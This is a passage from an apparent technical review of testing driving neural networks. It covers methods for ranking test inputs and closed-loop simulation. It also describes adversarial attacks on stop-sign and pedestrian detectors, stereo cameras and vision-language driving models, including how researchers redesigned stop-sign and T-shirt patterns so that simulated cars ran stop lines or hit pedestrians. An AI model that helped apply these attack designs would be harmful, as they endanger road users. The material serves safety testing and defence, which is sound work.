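The methods that found the most failures were not the best at choosing inputs for retraining. In classification, a version of neuron coverage that accounts for how strongly each neuron responds gave the largest average gain in accuracy, 4.4 points. PACE, which picks representative inputs from clusters, gained 4.2 points. Over all 30 settings, random choice gained 4.0 points and the best method gained 4.5.

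Retraining on the inputs selected by surprise lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The average was negative because accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points on two pools of Android apps from later years. In the other 20 settings, accuracy rose by about 2 points on average, still less than with most of the other methods.

In steering, PACE had the highest average gain, 5.3 points, but nearly all of it came from the pool with adversarial images, where accuracy rose by 41 points. The average gain over the other seven settings was 0.2 points. One steering network became slightly worse whichever method chose the images. Adding 50 to 200 images can improve a network's performance on a kind of input it has never seen, but improves it little on ordinary roads.

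For retraining, the order of the methods also changed with the labelling budget. A method that favours varied inputs ranked last with 50 labels, gaining 0.9 points, and first with 200, gaining 4.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend varied inputs for retraining when the budget is large. For finding failures and estimating accuracy, the order stayed much the same at every budget.

### Simple scores against elaborate ones

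Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the original DeepGini experiments with new code. They compared DeepGini with 38 other ranking methods on pictures of digits and clothing, small colour photographs and film reviews. Each task had an ordinary test set and a corrupted one. They ran every experiment 100 times with separately trained networks, because chance during training can change which method looks best.

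DeepGini's APFD scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for random order. On every test set, ranking by 1 minus the highest probability scored within 0.003 of DeepGini, so testers have little reason to prefer DeepGini's more complex formula. Ranking by the margin between the top two probabilities also came within 0.01 of DeepGini on every set.

Most versions of neuron coverage scored close to 0.5, although one reached 0.70 on corrupted digits. On film reviews, a version of coverage scored only 0.27, so it tended to put failures near the end of the list. Coverage also did poorly on reviews in Zhang and colleagues' study. Neither result supports using coverage to find classification failures, but both are consistent with its success on most of the steering networks.

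Results for surprise differ between the two studies. DeepGini beat distance-based surprise on all eight test sets in Weiss and Tonella's experiments (0.74 to 0.66 on ordinary film reviews, for example), but surprise found nearly twice as many failures as DeepGini in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Part of the explanation may be that APFD measures the whole order, while Zhang and colleagues' main results cover at most the first 200 inputs, less than 1% of a pool of 25,000 reviews. Surprise scores also depend on which layer supplies the neuron outputs and how much of the training data the search covers. Even so, 98% of the reviews selected by surprise for one network were failures, although the network was wrong on only one review in eight. A result that strong needs to be repeated independently before testers rely on it. Surprise was again much slower, taking nearly 18 minutes to rank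 a digit test set that DeepGini ranked in under two seconds.

### When confidence misleads

Adversarial examples can make DeepGini look better or worse than it is, depending on when the attack stops. Many attacks make only the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which leaves the correct class close behind the winning one, so the output still looks uncertain. With two classes, the wrong answer might win by 0.51 to 0.49, which gives a DeepGini score of 0.50 and puts the image at the top of the ranking. Attacks that continue past that point, as PGD can, make the model more confident in the wrong answer and so move the image down the ranking.

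The original experiments reported an APFD above 0.98 for DeepGini on adversarial images. Weiss and Tonella consider the use of such images a serious flaw. When they tested DeepGini on corrupted digits instead, its APFD was 0.88. This is still far above the result for random order, and it is a better guide to how DeepGini performs in unplanned conditions such as blur.

Labeling uncertain inputs that the network classifies correctly wastes effort. In Zhang and colleagues' classification tests, more than half of the inputs that DeepGini chose were classified correctly. They also mention earlier work by Hu and colleagues that challenged selection methods with this kind of input. In a pool of driving data, the network might correctly identify 3,000 distant cars at 55% confidence but mistake 300 nearby pedestrians for poles at 90% confidence. A tester who could label only 1,000 inputs, and began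 with the least confident predictions, would label only cars and miss every pedestrian error.

Developers of newer rankings reply that confidence is only one source of evidence. Zheng and colleagues, who developed CertPri, report that it was 1.4 to 2 times as robust as the methods they compared it with. Other recent methods use saved checkpoints or internal features to find confident errors. The reply is reasonable, but so far the evidence for it comes mainly from tests by the methods' own developers. Weiss and Tonella's study dates from 2022, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison covers 15 methods from 2014 to 2023 but not CertPri. Until an independent comparison covers the newer rankings, labelling some inputs at random is the safer way to look for confident errors.

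### A closer look at one new method

Papers on test selection often cite self-driving accidents but run their experiments on much simpler tasks. *DeepGini* (2019) mentions accidents involving Google and Tesla cars, but its APFD results come only from handwritten digits. Rahman and Eisty also mention self-driving accidents, but they tested their method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). They trained two networks on each dataset, attacked each network in two ways and altered the substitute network in three ways, for 24 comparisons in total.

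Their results don't support their conclusion that their method consistently beats the alternatives. Their main measure is a fault detection rate that counts failures instead of clusters. It divides the number of failures in the selected set by the size of that set or the number of failures in the pool, whichever is smaller. Averaged over the 24 comparisons, their method scored 0.91, random choice 0.89 and ranking by the highest probability 0.92. Their method came first in 12 comparisons and did worse than random choice in 8.

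One comparison includes two impossible rates, 1.058 for random choice and 1.003 for another baseline. The rate can't exceed 1 because a selected set can't contain more failures than it has inputs, or more than the pool holds. Six scores for the variety of failures also exceed their theoretical maximum of 1. These may be calculation or transcription errors, but they make small differences between methods hard to trust.

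The high scores for random choice suggest a larger problem. Suppose the network fails on a share r of the pool and the tester selects a share s at random. On average, the selected set will contain a share s of the failures, so the detection rate should be r or s, whichever is larger.

The networks failed on 25% to 42% of the attacked images, too few to explain an average score of 0.89. The selected sets probably contained about nine-tenths of the pool. This is an inference, because Rahman and Eisty don't report the sizes of the sets, and it would be wrong if the pools contained far more failures than the published accuracy figures imply. If it is right, a tester would label about 89% of the images to find about 91% of the failures, which saves almost no labeling.

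Rahman and Eisty's method ordered the tests within its selected sets no better than chance. They rescaled APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best 1, which puts a random order at about 0.5. The method scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in all 24 comparisons. A tester who labelled only the first half of a selected set would have found about half of its failures.

Retraining on the selected images raised accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons. In the other three, which all involved the same digit-recognition network and attack, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 percentage points, while retraining on random images raised it by 14 to 19 points. Random images did better in eight of the 24 comparisons, including these three.

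The method has the advantage of needing only predicted labels, but random selection doesn't need even those, and these experiments don't show that the method is worth the extra computation.

### Evidence from car makers

In Hyundai's study, Kim and colleagues used real driving data and measured how much people would miss if they left the bottom of a ranked list unlabelled, rather than how many failures appear at the top. The network divided frames from fisheye cameras into vehicles, lanes, road markings and other regions. For each of 2,186 test frames, the researchers compared the frame's surprise score with intersection over union, the overlap between the network's regions and those that people had drawn.

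More surprising frames tended to have worse overlap. The rank correlation between surprise and overlap was −0.72 for the road surface, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes, where −1 would mean that a more surprising frame always had worse overlap. These figures use the fast version of surprise based on Mahalanobis distance. It processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 for an older version, and ranked the frames in almost the same order.

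The researchers then simulated leaving the least surprising frames unlabelled and accepting the network's output for them as correct. With half the frames unlabelled, fewer than 5% of the unlabelled frames had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. With 40% unlabelled, the average overlap for vehicles in the unlabelled frames was almost 0.9.

The remaining errors could still matter, because if 500 of the unlabelled frames contained vehicles, up to 25 could have poor vehicle regions that nobody would check. An overlap of 0.5 is also a lenient standard, and the study calculated one overlap for all the vehicles in a frame. If a lorry fills 20,000 pixels and a motorcycle fills 400, a network that outlines the lorry perfectly and misses the motorcycle still scores 0.98. The network had no class for pedestrians, so the study can't show whether frames containing pedestrians could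 safely go unchecked.

The rankings were also useful for planning what to record next. The most surprising frames often showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night. Engineers could see this without labelling any frames, then collect more like them.

Choosing frames by surprise didn't reliably improve retraining. Kim and colleagues added 10%, 20% or 30% more frames to a training set of 16,750, choosing the most surprising, the least surprising or random frames with vehicles. Overlap for vehicle bodies rose from 0.38 to between 0.42 and 0.44 in every case. The most surprising frames helped most at 10%, the least surprising at 20% and random frames at 30%. They trained only one network for each combination, so differences this small could be due to chance.

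PRIMA's developers tried their mutation-based ranking on four scene-recognition networks at a large car maker. They measured how early misclassified images appeared in the ranking, which is closer to the usual purpose of ranking than what the Hyundai study measured. But scene recognition labels a whole image, so the trial gives little evidence of how well PRIMA would find missed pedestrians or misplaced bounding boxes. The trial was also not independent, and PRIMA is slow, which would be a drawback on a large pool of driving footage.

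### Choosing a method for each purpose

The evidence supports different starting points for different jobs.

| Purpose | Where to start | Evidence from driving data |
|---|---|---|
| Find classification failures | 1 minus the highest probability | None in the two independent comparisons |
| Find steering errors | Neuron coverage | Better than random choice in seven of eight settings |
| Save labels in segmentation | Mahalanobis surprise | Hyundai frames, without a pedestrian class |
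| Find different faults | Uncertain inputs mixed with random ones | None for this mixture |
| Estimate accuracy | Random choice | Average error of 1.6 points in steering |
| Choose images for retraining | Varied or representative images | Little gain in steering except on attacked images |

None of these studies tested rankings for object detectors or LiDAR networks, which find most of the objects a car has to avoid. A manufacturer therefore has to check any ranking on its own data. It can do this without buying new labels if it has labelled frames that it didn't use for training.

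Suppose a tester has 2,000 labeled frames and the network fails on 100 of them. The tester sorts the frames by each candidate score and counts the failures among the first 200. A random order would find about 10. If the confidence score finds 45 and a much slower method finds 47, the slower method probably isn't worth the extra time. But if the slower method finds 20 failures involving pedestrians that the confidence score missed, it may be worth running both. Counting all failures from the same clip as one keeps a single long clip from deciding the comparison.

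For a new pool, the tester can divide the labeling budget between top-ranked frames and frames chosen at random from the whole pool, for example 700 and 300 of 1,000 labels. The random frames give an estimate of the failure rate that the ranking hasn't distorted. The estimate is rough, because a network that fails on 1% of frames would fail on only about three of the 300. The random frames also give some chance of finding an error the network made with high confidence. If several of the random failures rank low, the tester should choose a larger share of the next frames at random or try a different score. The tester should repeat the comparison after each major change to the network, because even among the four steering networks, the best method on one did worse than random choice on another.

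## Checking whether a network failure becomes a driving failure

Ranking a missed stop sign at the top of a tester's list doesn't show whether the car would have driven past the sign, because the rest of the driving software may correct the error, ignore it or make it worse. To find out, testers run the network together with the tracker, planner and controller, first on recordings, then in simulation and finally on a track.

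### Why some errors do no harm and others do a lot

A tracker usually starts following an object only after several detections in a row, and drops it only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings from three systems. Baidu's Apollo driving software needs four detections to start a track and six misses to delete it. Autoware, an open-source system, needs three and five, and a tracker from a research paper needs four and forty. At 20 frames a second, the misses needed to delete a track take 0.3, 0.25 and 2 seconds, respectively.

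Suppose a sticker makes the network miss a stop sign in 70% of frames, with each frame independent of the others. The chance of missing the sign in all of six given frames is 0.7⁶, or 12%, and for forty frames it is less than one in a million. If the sticker works in 98% of frames, these chances rise to 89% and 45%. So an attack that fools the network in most frames may have no effect on the car, while a somewhat stronger one may succeed on most approaches. Real misses tend to cluster, so long runs of misses are more common than this calculation implies.

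Other sensors can also detect an object the network misses, and a planner that slows down before every crossing gives the network more time to detect it.

These protections work less well against false objects. Emergency braking can't wait two seconds for more evidence, so a phantom obstacle that lasts a few frames may trigger it. Steering errors can also grow. If a car travelling at 50 km/h points two degrees off course for one second, it drifts sideways by about half a metre. The next images then show the road from an unusual position, where the network may do worse and steer the car further off course.

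### Replay, simulation and track tests

In a replay, the tester feeds recorded sensor data to the software. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between running one network to compare its output with labels and running the whole system to compare its planned path with the original driver's. Replay takes few resources, is repeatable and uses real images, so it works well for checking whether the tracker kept tracking a pedestrian and how late the brake command came.

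When driving software is tested on a recorded drive, its decisions don't change the recording. If the original driver stopped for a pedestrian, the recording shows the car slowing down even when the software would have accelerated. The software then has more time to detect the pedestrian than it would have had on the road.

A closed-loop test removes this limitation because the simulator moves the car according to the software's commands and generates the next images from its new position. The tester can then count collisions and missed stop lines instead of wrong frames. In Sahu and colleagues' experiments, however, the simulator advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds and waited for the software's output before each step. Software that needed half a second per frame would have driven just as well as software that needed a hundredth of a second, so a tester using this mode has to add the real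 delay.

Simulated traffic also varies between runs. A small change in the car's braking alters how nearby vehicles behave, so a single collision may have little to do with the fault under test. The tester needs several runs with the fault and several without it.

Track tests use the real sensors, computers and brakes. They are slow and expensive, and they must not put people at risk, so testers reserve them for a few important scenarios. Testers can also combine these methods. For example, a tester can film a real altered sign, measure how often the network misses it at each distance, and reproduce those errors in a simulator.

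### Stop signs that fooled the network but not the car

Wang and colleagues used this combination to test whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car break the law. They chose the strongest known attack for each of four detectors: three versions of YOLO, and Faster R-CNN, which is slower. One detector had two attacks, making five detector-attack pairs. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt two of the three attack methods and used images supplied by the developers of the third.

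The researchers placed full-size printed signs at the roadside, whereas earlier studies had often filmed signs straight ahead. They recorded the signs with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured the detection rate in nine distance ranges with at least 400 frames in each. In the simulator, they deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulated car combined a standard tracker with a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. It made ten approaches at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph.

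The car never crossed the stop line, although the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average. The attacks worked mostly at long range, and the network usually recognised the sign again before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the network still detected the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker never lost it.

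The frame counts also overstated the attacks' effect. The highest-scoring attack, against YOLO v2, hid the sign in 71% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. But YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so by the same measure that sign would have gone undetected in 66% of frames.

Wang and colleagues traced the weakness of the attacks to two design choices. Their developers had given every apparent size of the sign equal weight, but a moving car sees some sizes much more often than others. If a sign is L metres wide, its width in the image is s = Lf/D pixels, where D is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a constant speed v and a frame rate η, the number of frames per pixel of apparent size is

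ηLf / (v × s²).

A sign that looks half as large therefore appears in four times as many frames per pixel of size. The earlier attacks also ignored the car's stopping distance. Fooling the network does not affect whether the car can stop in time if the car is already too close to stop or still too far away to recognise an ordinary sign.

The researchers redesigned the attacks to match the sizes at which a stop sign appears from a moving car and to concentrate on the distances that matter for stopping. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. With only one of the changes, the average was 20% or 28%. These averages exclude speeds at which the car ran past an ordinary stop sign.

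With the redesigned sign for YOLO v5, the car ran past the line in every run at 35 mph, in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in none at 25 mph. It always stopped at 25 mph because the network recognised the sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, where there was still room to brake. A further change to the pattern raised the violation rate at 25 mph to only 10%.

The finding that the older attacks caused no violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. When the researchers varied the tracker and brakes at 35 mph, an older attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. All of these violations occurred with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², which stops the car in 36 metres, and none with braking of 6 m/s², which stops it in about 20 metres. The redesigned attack caused violations in about 98% of runs across the same settings.

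An older attack on pedestrian detection, which used a patterned T-shirt, was already dangerous before any redesign. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the person wearing the shirt, averaged over the three YOLO detectors.

| Speed | Original T-shirt | Redesigned T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

The published collision rates don't include one for a person in an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' limited range may account for some of the collisions at higher speeds.

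The experiment is strong evidence that frame counts alone can't show whether an attack endangers a car, but weaker evidence about how often these attacks would work. With ten runs per setting, zero violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. Deleting detections at random also spreads out the misses, which would probably cluster on a real road and make the tracker lose the sign more often. However, the experiment may overstate the risk in other ways, because the attackers had full knowledge of the detector and the car had no LiDAR or map to fall back on.

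### Cars that remember a sign

Commercial cars can keep a sign in memory for much longer than a tracker does. Wang and colleagues investigated this memory in their later tests on four commercial models, where 28 of 30 attack combinations failed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models reacted in every trial as if the sign were still there. These models dropped a stop sign from memory only after passing its position, and displayed a new speed limit only when they reached the sign's position.

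This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, and an attack hides the sign 90% of the time on each. The attack has to succeed all ten times, which happens in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. A false sign that fools the car 10% of the time on each chance has to succeed only once, and it does so at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches.

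When the researchers recalculated published results this way, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the network. The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars.

Long-term memory can't be the only reason the cars resisted attacks, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the only model that any attack fooled had it. The slow test speed may also have helped. The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so they took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. That gave the network about six times as many frames to recognise the sign. The tests also recorded only what the car displayed to the driver, and a car that displays a stop sign doesn't necessarily brake for it.

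### Half a second of false distance

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the images from two lenses. An object's position shifts by d pixels between the images, and its distance is fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, a vehicle 20 metres away shifts by 6 pixels. If the vehicle carries regular stripes, the software may match one stripe with its neighbour and calculate a shift of 10 pixels, giving a distance of 12 metres.

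In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, repeating patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of misleading depth triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

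According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and ran tests with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that misleading patterns also occur naturally, for example on fences.

The danger to vehicles behind is easy to estimate. Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² and the second brakes equally hard, the second hits it at about 17 km/h. With a gap of 17 metres, the second car would just have stopped in time.

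Half a second is only ten frames at 20 frames a second. A tester looking for phantom obstacles therefore needs to keep short errors that would hardly matter in a search for missed signs. The stereo test shows that a false distance can cause braking, but a test of one system doesn't show how often fences or railings would cause the same reaction in traffic.

### End-to-end driving models

Closed-loop tests are especially useful for end-to-end models that don't output the objects they detect. Sahu and colleagues tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They added blur, faint ghost objects or strips of false colour to the camera images and left the LiDAR and other sensors untouched.

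The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

| Camera blur | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th frame | 18 | 26 |
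| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Working LiDAR did not prevent these failures. Even blurring about two frames a second led to two collisions. Interfuser did better under occasional blur, which the researchers attribute to a separate safety controller that limits its actions.

Smaller differences in score are hard to interpret because the researchers appear to have run each setting only once, on one route. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine runs with false colour, compared with 74 without any attack. Strong false colour in every fourth frame did not harm Transfuser's driving, but three collisions followed when it was applied in every 11th frame. Chance in the simulated traffic may explain much of this variation.

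The score can also hide the type of failure. Interfuser scored 74 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it committed no violations. Under occasional blur, it scored 70 and ran a red light. Under continuous strong false colour, Transfuser stopped after about three metres and scored 0.26, which is useless as driving but much safer than the run with 11 collisions. A safety tester should therefore report collisions and violations separately from progress.

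### Vision-language models

Patches on ordinary advertising panels can change the advice given by models that describe a scene in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in two simulated scenes. In one, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, with a patch on a bus shelter. In the other, it drove along a motorway at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier to the right and a patch on a billboard.

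The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the patch. The researchers sampled a frame every half-second, and the longest run of unsafe recommendations averaged six to eight frames, or about three seconds, so waiting for several frames to agree would be a poor defence.

The patches often removed the pedestrian from the model's description. Dolphins' descriptions included the pedestrian in 92% of ordinary frames but only 21% of attacked ones. LeapVAD's descriptions included the pedestrian in 48% of attacked frames, but it recommended the unsafe action in 68% of all attacked frames. In at least 16% of attacked frames, therefore, LeapVAD's description included the pedestrian and it still recommended driving on. A test that only checked whether the description included the pedestrian would have passed those frames.

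An attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, that patches made for one of these three models kept 73% to 91% of their success on the others. Transferred patches worked in 65% to 79% of frames. The researchers suggest that shared image encoders partly explain the transfer, since the two models with the most similar encoders were also the most vulnerable to each other's patches.

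Both studies count recommendations instead of crashes, and the patches existed only in simulation. A car that used such a model only for occasional advice, alongside a faster network that tracks objects, might not act on a suggestion to drive towards a pedestrian. The results show that the models are easy to mislead, but the risk to a car depends on how much control the model has.

### How well offline scores predict the drive

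The stop-sign experiment is one of the few to compare frame counts directly with driving outcomes. In the table, the critical range starts at the distance where the network can first recognise an ordinary sign and ends at the last point where the car can still stop.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical range | Violations at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, YOLO v2 | 71% | 33% | 0% |
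| Redesigned, YOLO v2 | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Original, YOLO v3 | 53% | 34% | 0% |
| Redesigned, YOLO v3 | 70% | 66% | 40% |
| Original, YOLO v5 | 41% | 27% | 0% |
| Redesigned, YOLO v5 | 62% | 57% | 0% |

Over all distances, the original attack on YOLO v2 looks slightly stronger than the redesigned one on YOLO v3, but only the redesigned attack made the car run past the line. The miss rate within the critical range ranks the two correctly. Of the 12 versions the researchers tried, including those with only one of the two changes, none with a miss rate below 40% in that range caused a violation at 25 mph, while four of the five above 50% did. This suggests that a fairly simple offline measure can predict driving outcomes much better than the usual one, although 12 related attacks on one type of sign are a small sample.

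Offline tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path. They added errors like those a speech recogniser might make, such as scrambled words, to its text instructions. On single recorded scenes, the errors noticeably worsened the planned path in 34% of cases for the first version and 12% for the second. In closed-loop simulation, the car went clearly off its normal course in 72% of drives with the first version and 48% with the second.

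The increase is partly because the two tests defined success differently. The offline test tried many different errors on one prediction and counted a success if any of them worked. The closed-loop test used one random error each time the model ran, but counted a success if the car strayed far enough during any sufficiently long stretch of the drive, so small deviations could add up.

Neither figure is a crash rate. When an offline attack on the first version's path succeeded, the collision rate rose by about 6 percentage points, to 16%. Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, so a tester can't rely on that reasoning to predict how the car will drive.

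A more general approach is to weight each perception error by its effect on the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler's *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics*, which the stop-sign study cites as earlier work on this gap, belongs to this line of research. The tester runs the planner twice, once with the correct objects and once with the network's output, and compares the results. If the planner assigns probabilities to possible actions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

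Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of action i with the correct objects, and qᵢ is its probability with the network's output. Suppose that when a pedestrian is included in the planner's input, the planner would brake with 90% probability and continue with 10%. If the network misses the pedestrian, these change to 20% and 80%, and the divergence is 1.15. If it misses a distant parked car instead, the probability of braking might change only from 90% to 88%, a divergence of 0.002, although a count of missed objects would treat the two misses as equal.

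This measure depends on the planner. A planner that drives too fast past parked vans may produce the same bad plan with or without the network's error, in which case the divergence is zero. The measure also covers one moment at a time, so it misses errors that build up as the car moves. It is best suited to choosing which recorded failures to try in simulation.

### Choosing which drives to simulate

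Ranking whole drives differs from ranking single images because some drives take much longer to run. Suppose one ten-minute drive has a 30% chance of revealing a failure, and five two-minute drives each have a 10% chance. The long drive reveals 0.3 failures on average, while the five short ones reveal 0.5 in the same total time.

SDC-Prioritizer, which Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, aims to run quick and varied tests first. The tool describes each road by up to 16 features, such as its length and the number of left and right turns, so it needs no results from earlier runs. A genetic algorithm then searches for test orders that balance running time and variety. A test fails if the simulated car leaves its lane.

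The best version took 25.5% less time than a random order to find failures. It took only 3% less time than a simple greedy method, which always adds the road most unlike those already chosen, but it found about 63 more failures than that method in the first fifth of the running time. Calculating the order added less than 0.5% to the time needed to run the tests.

Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, use information from earlier drives as well. Their method divides roads into straight sections, left curves and right curves, then groups sections that have similar shapes and led to similar driving, as measured by changes in speed, steering and turning rate and by distance from the lane centre. It selects roads that together cover every group and runs the most difficult ones first, ranking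 roads higher if the car has failed on them before.

The researchers tested the method with DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images, on 32,580 simulated roads in 36 sets. They report that it removed 89% of the tests and kept 79% of the failures. Adding up the results for the individual sets gives a lower share of failures kept, because the 3,095 roads the method selected include 243 of the 345 failures, or 70%. At a minute per road, testing only the selected roads would take 52 hours instead of 543.

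The published comparison with random choice is wrong. In the first set, the method selected 147 of 973 roads. A random selection of that size should find about 15% of the failures, but the figure in the table is 0.17%. The researchers seem to have divided the expected number of detected failures by the number of roads instead of the total number of failures. With the correct divisor, random choice would be expected to find about 33 failures across all the sets, so the method found roughly seven times as many. The claim that the method finds up to 95 times as many failures in the first ten tests uses a correct baseline, though the table's figures for one set would mean that ten tests revealed 11 failures.

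Even a factor of seven may be an overestimate. When the method used only the shapes of the roads, it selected about 18% of the roads in one group of sets and found 18% of the failures, which is no better than chance. Adding data from earlier drives raised the share of failures found to 82%. If the researchers counted the failures in those same drives, the method was given data on the outcomes it was supposed to predict. A fairer test would rank the roads with data from one version of the software and count the failures of the next version.

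Both methods are for lane keeping, and neither ranks scenarios by what pedestrians or other vehicles do. For a new car, a tester could start with features that need no earlier runs, and add driving data once it is available. For city driving, the features would also have to include the speeds and positions of other road users, and how well the driver can see them.

### From the simulator to the road

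Researchers mostly agree that simulation is useful, but they have limited evidence on how well failures found in simulation carry over to real driving. The stop-sign study cites earlier work in which results from the same simulator closely matched those from equivalent real-world tests. Fernandez and colleagues make a similar argument about simulated patches, but say their own patches still need testing on a closed course.

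The redesigned attacks caused violations in about 70% of simulated runs, while published attacks succeeded in only 6.7% of tests on commercial cars. This gap is no evidence that the simulator was wrong, because the attackers in the simulation knew the detector, while those in the real-car tests had to guess. The real-car tests also left out the redesigned attacks, since nobody had shown that they work on an unfamiliar network.

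Failures may not even carry over from one simulator to another. Search algorithms originally generated Ali and colleagues' roads to make a car leave the road in a different simulator. DAVE-2 left the road on only about 1% of them. The driving software may explain part of this, but a road that is difficult for one combination of car and simulator is clearly not difficult for all combinations.

Some differences between a simulator and a real car have predictable effects. If the simulator pauses until the software responds, the test misses failures caused by slow responses, and if the simulated brakes are perfect, stopping distances are too short. Feeding the simulator errors measured on real objects, as in the stop-sign study, avoids failures caused by unrealistic images, but only for the light, weather and distances that were recorded.

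A manufacturer can measure the gap between simulation and track results for its own car by repeating some simulated scenarios on a track, including ones the car passed. Suppose it repeats 20 simulated failures and 20 simulated passes, and the car fails on the track in 14 of the first group and 2 of the second. If the full simulation contained 100 failures and 9,900 passes, those rates of 70% and 10% would imply about 70 real failures among the simulated failures and 990 among the simulated passes. These estimates are very rough with only 20 tests in each group, but they show that repeating only the simulated failures could miss most of the real ones.

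## Repairing the network and testing the repair

Once a failure has recurred in simulation or on a track, engineers look for its cause. Clustering groups it with similar failures, but someone still has to look at the images in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

### Finding what the training data lacks

If 40 of the 50 missed pedestrians in a cluster have a low sun behind them, backlight is an obvious possible cause, but the recordings may simply come from evening drives in which most pedestrians were backlit. The engineers should therefore compare the misses with pedestrians the network detected on the same drives. If only 8% of those were backlit, the case for backlight as the cause is much stronger. A simulator can then test whether backlight causes the misses by moving the sun and changing nothing else.

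The next step is to count backlit pedestrians in the training data. If there are hardly any, the engineers can search old recordings for more, film new ones or simulate them, and then retrain the network. This repair fails when the new images share an incidental feature. For example, a network trained on 500 new backlit pedestrians at one crossing may learn to recognise the crossing instead. The gain may also be small, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' steering networks on ordinary roads.

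If the training data already contains plenty of backlit pedestrians and the network still misses them, the labels may be at fault. Labellers who skip figures they can barely see teach the network to ignore them. Or the glare may have pushed every pixel around the pedestrian to maximum brightness, leaving nothing in the image for the network to detect. Retraining can't fix that, so the car needs a better camera or another sensor.

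### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repairs weaknesses to deliberate changes by attacking the network while it learns. Engineers write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ denotes the network's weights, δ the change to the image, and E the average over the training data. The inner part finds the change within the limit ε that increases the loss L most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with an attack such as PGD.

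The four-pixel classifier from earlier can show one training step. It had weights (1, −2, 3, −1) and a constant of 0.2, and the attack changed the pedestrian image to x′ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65), with a score s of −0.15, or "no pedestrian". A common loss for an image that does contain a pedestrian is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which comes to 0.77 here. To reduce it, the training step changes each weight by

η × x′ᵢ / (1 + eˢ),

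where η is the learning rate, and changes the constant by η / (1 + eˢ). With η = 0.5, the weights become (1.12, −1.88, 3.07, −0.83) and the constant becomes 0.47. The attacked image now scores 0.36, so the classifier detects the pedestrian. The weights have kept their signs, so a fresh attack produces the same image and does no better.

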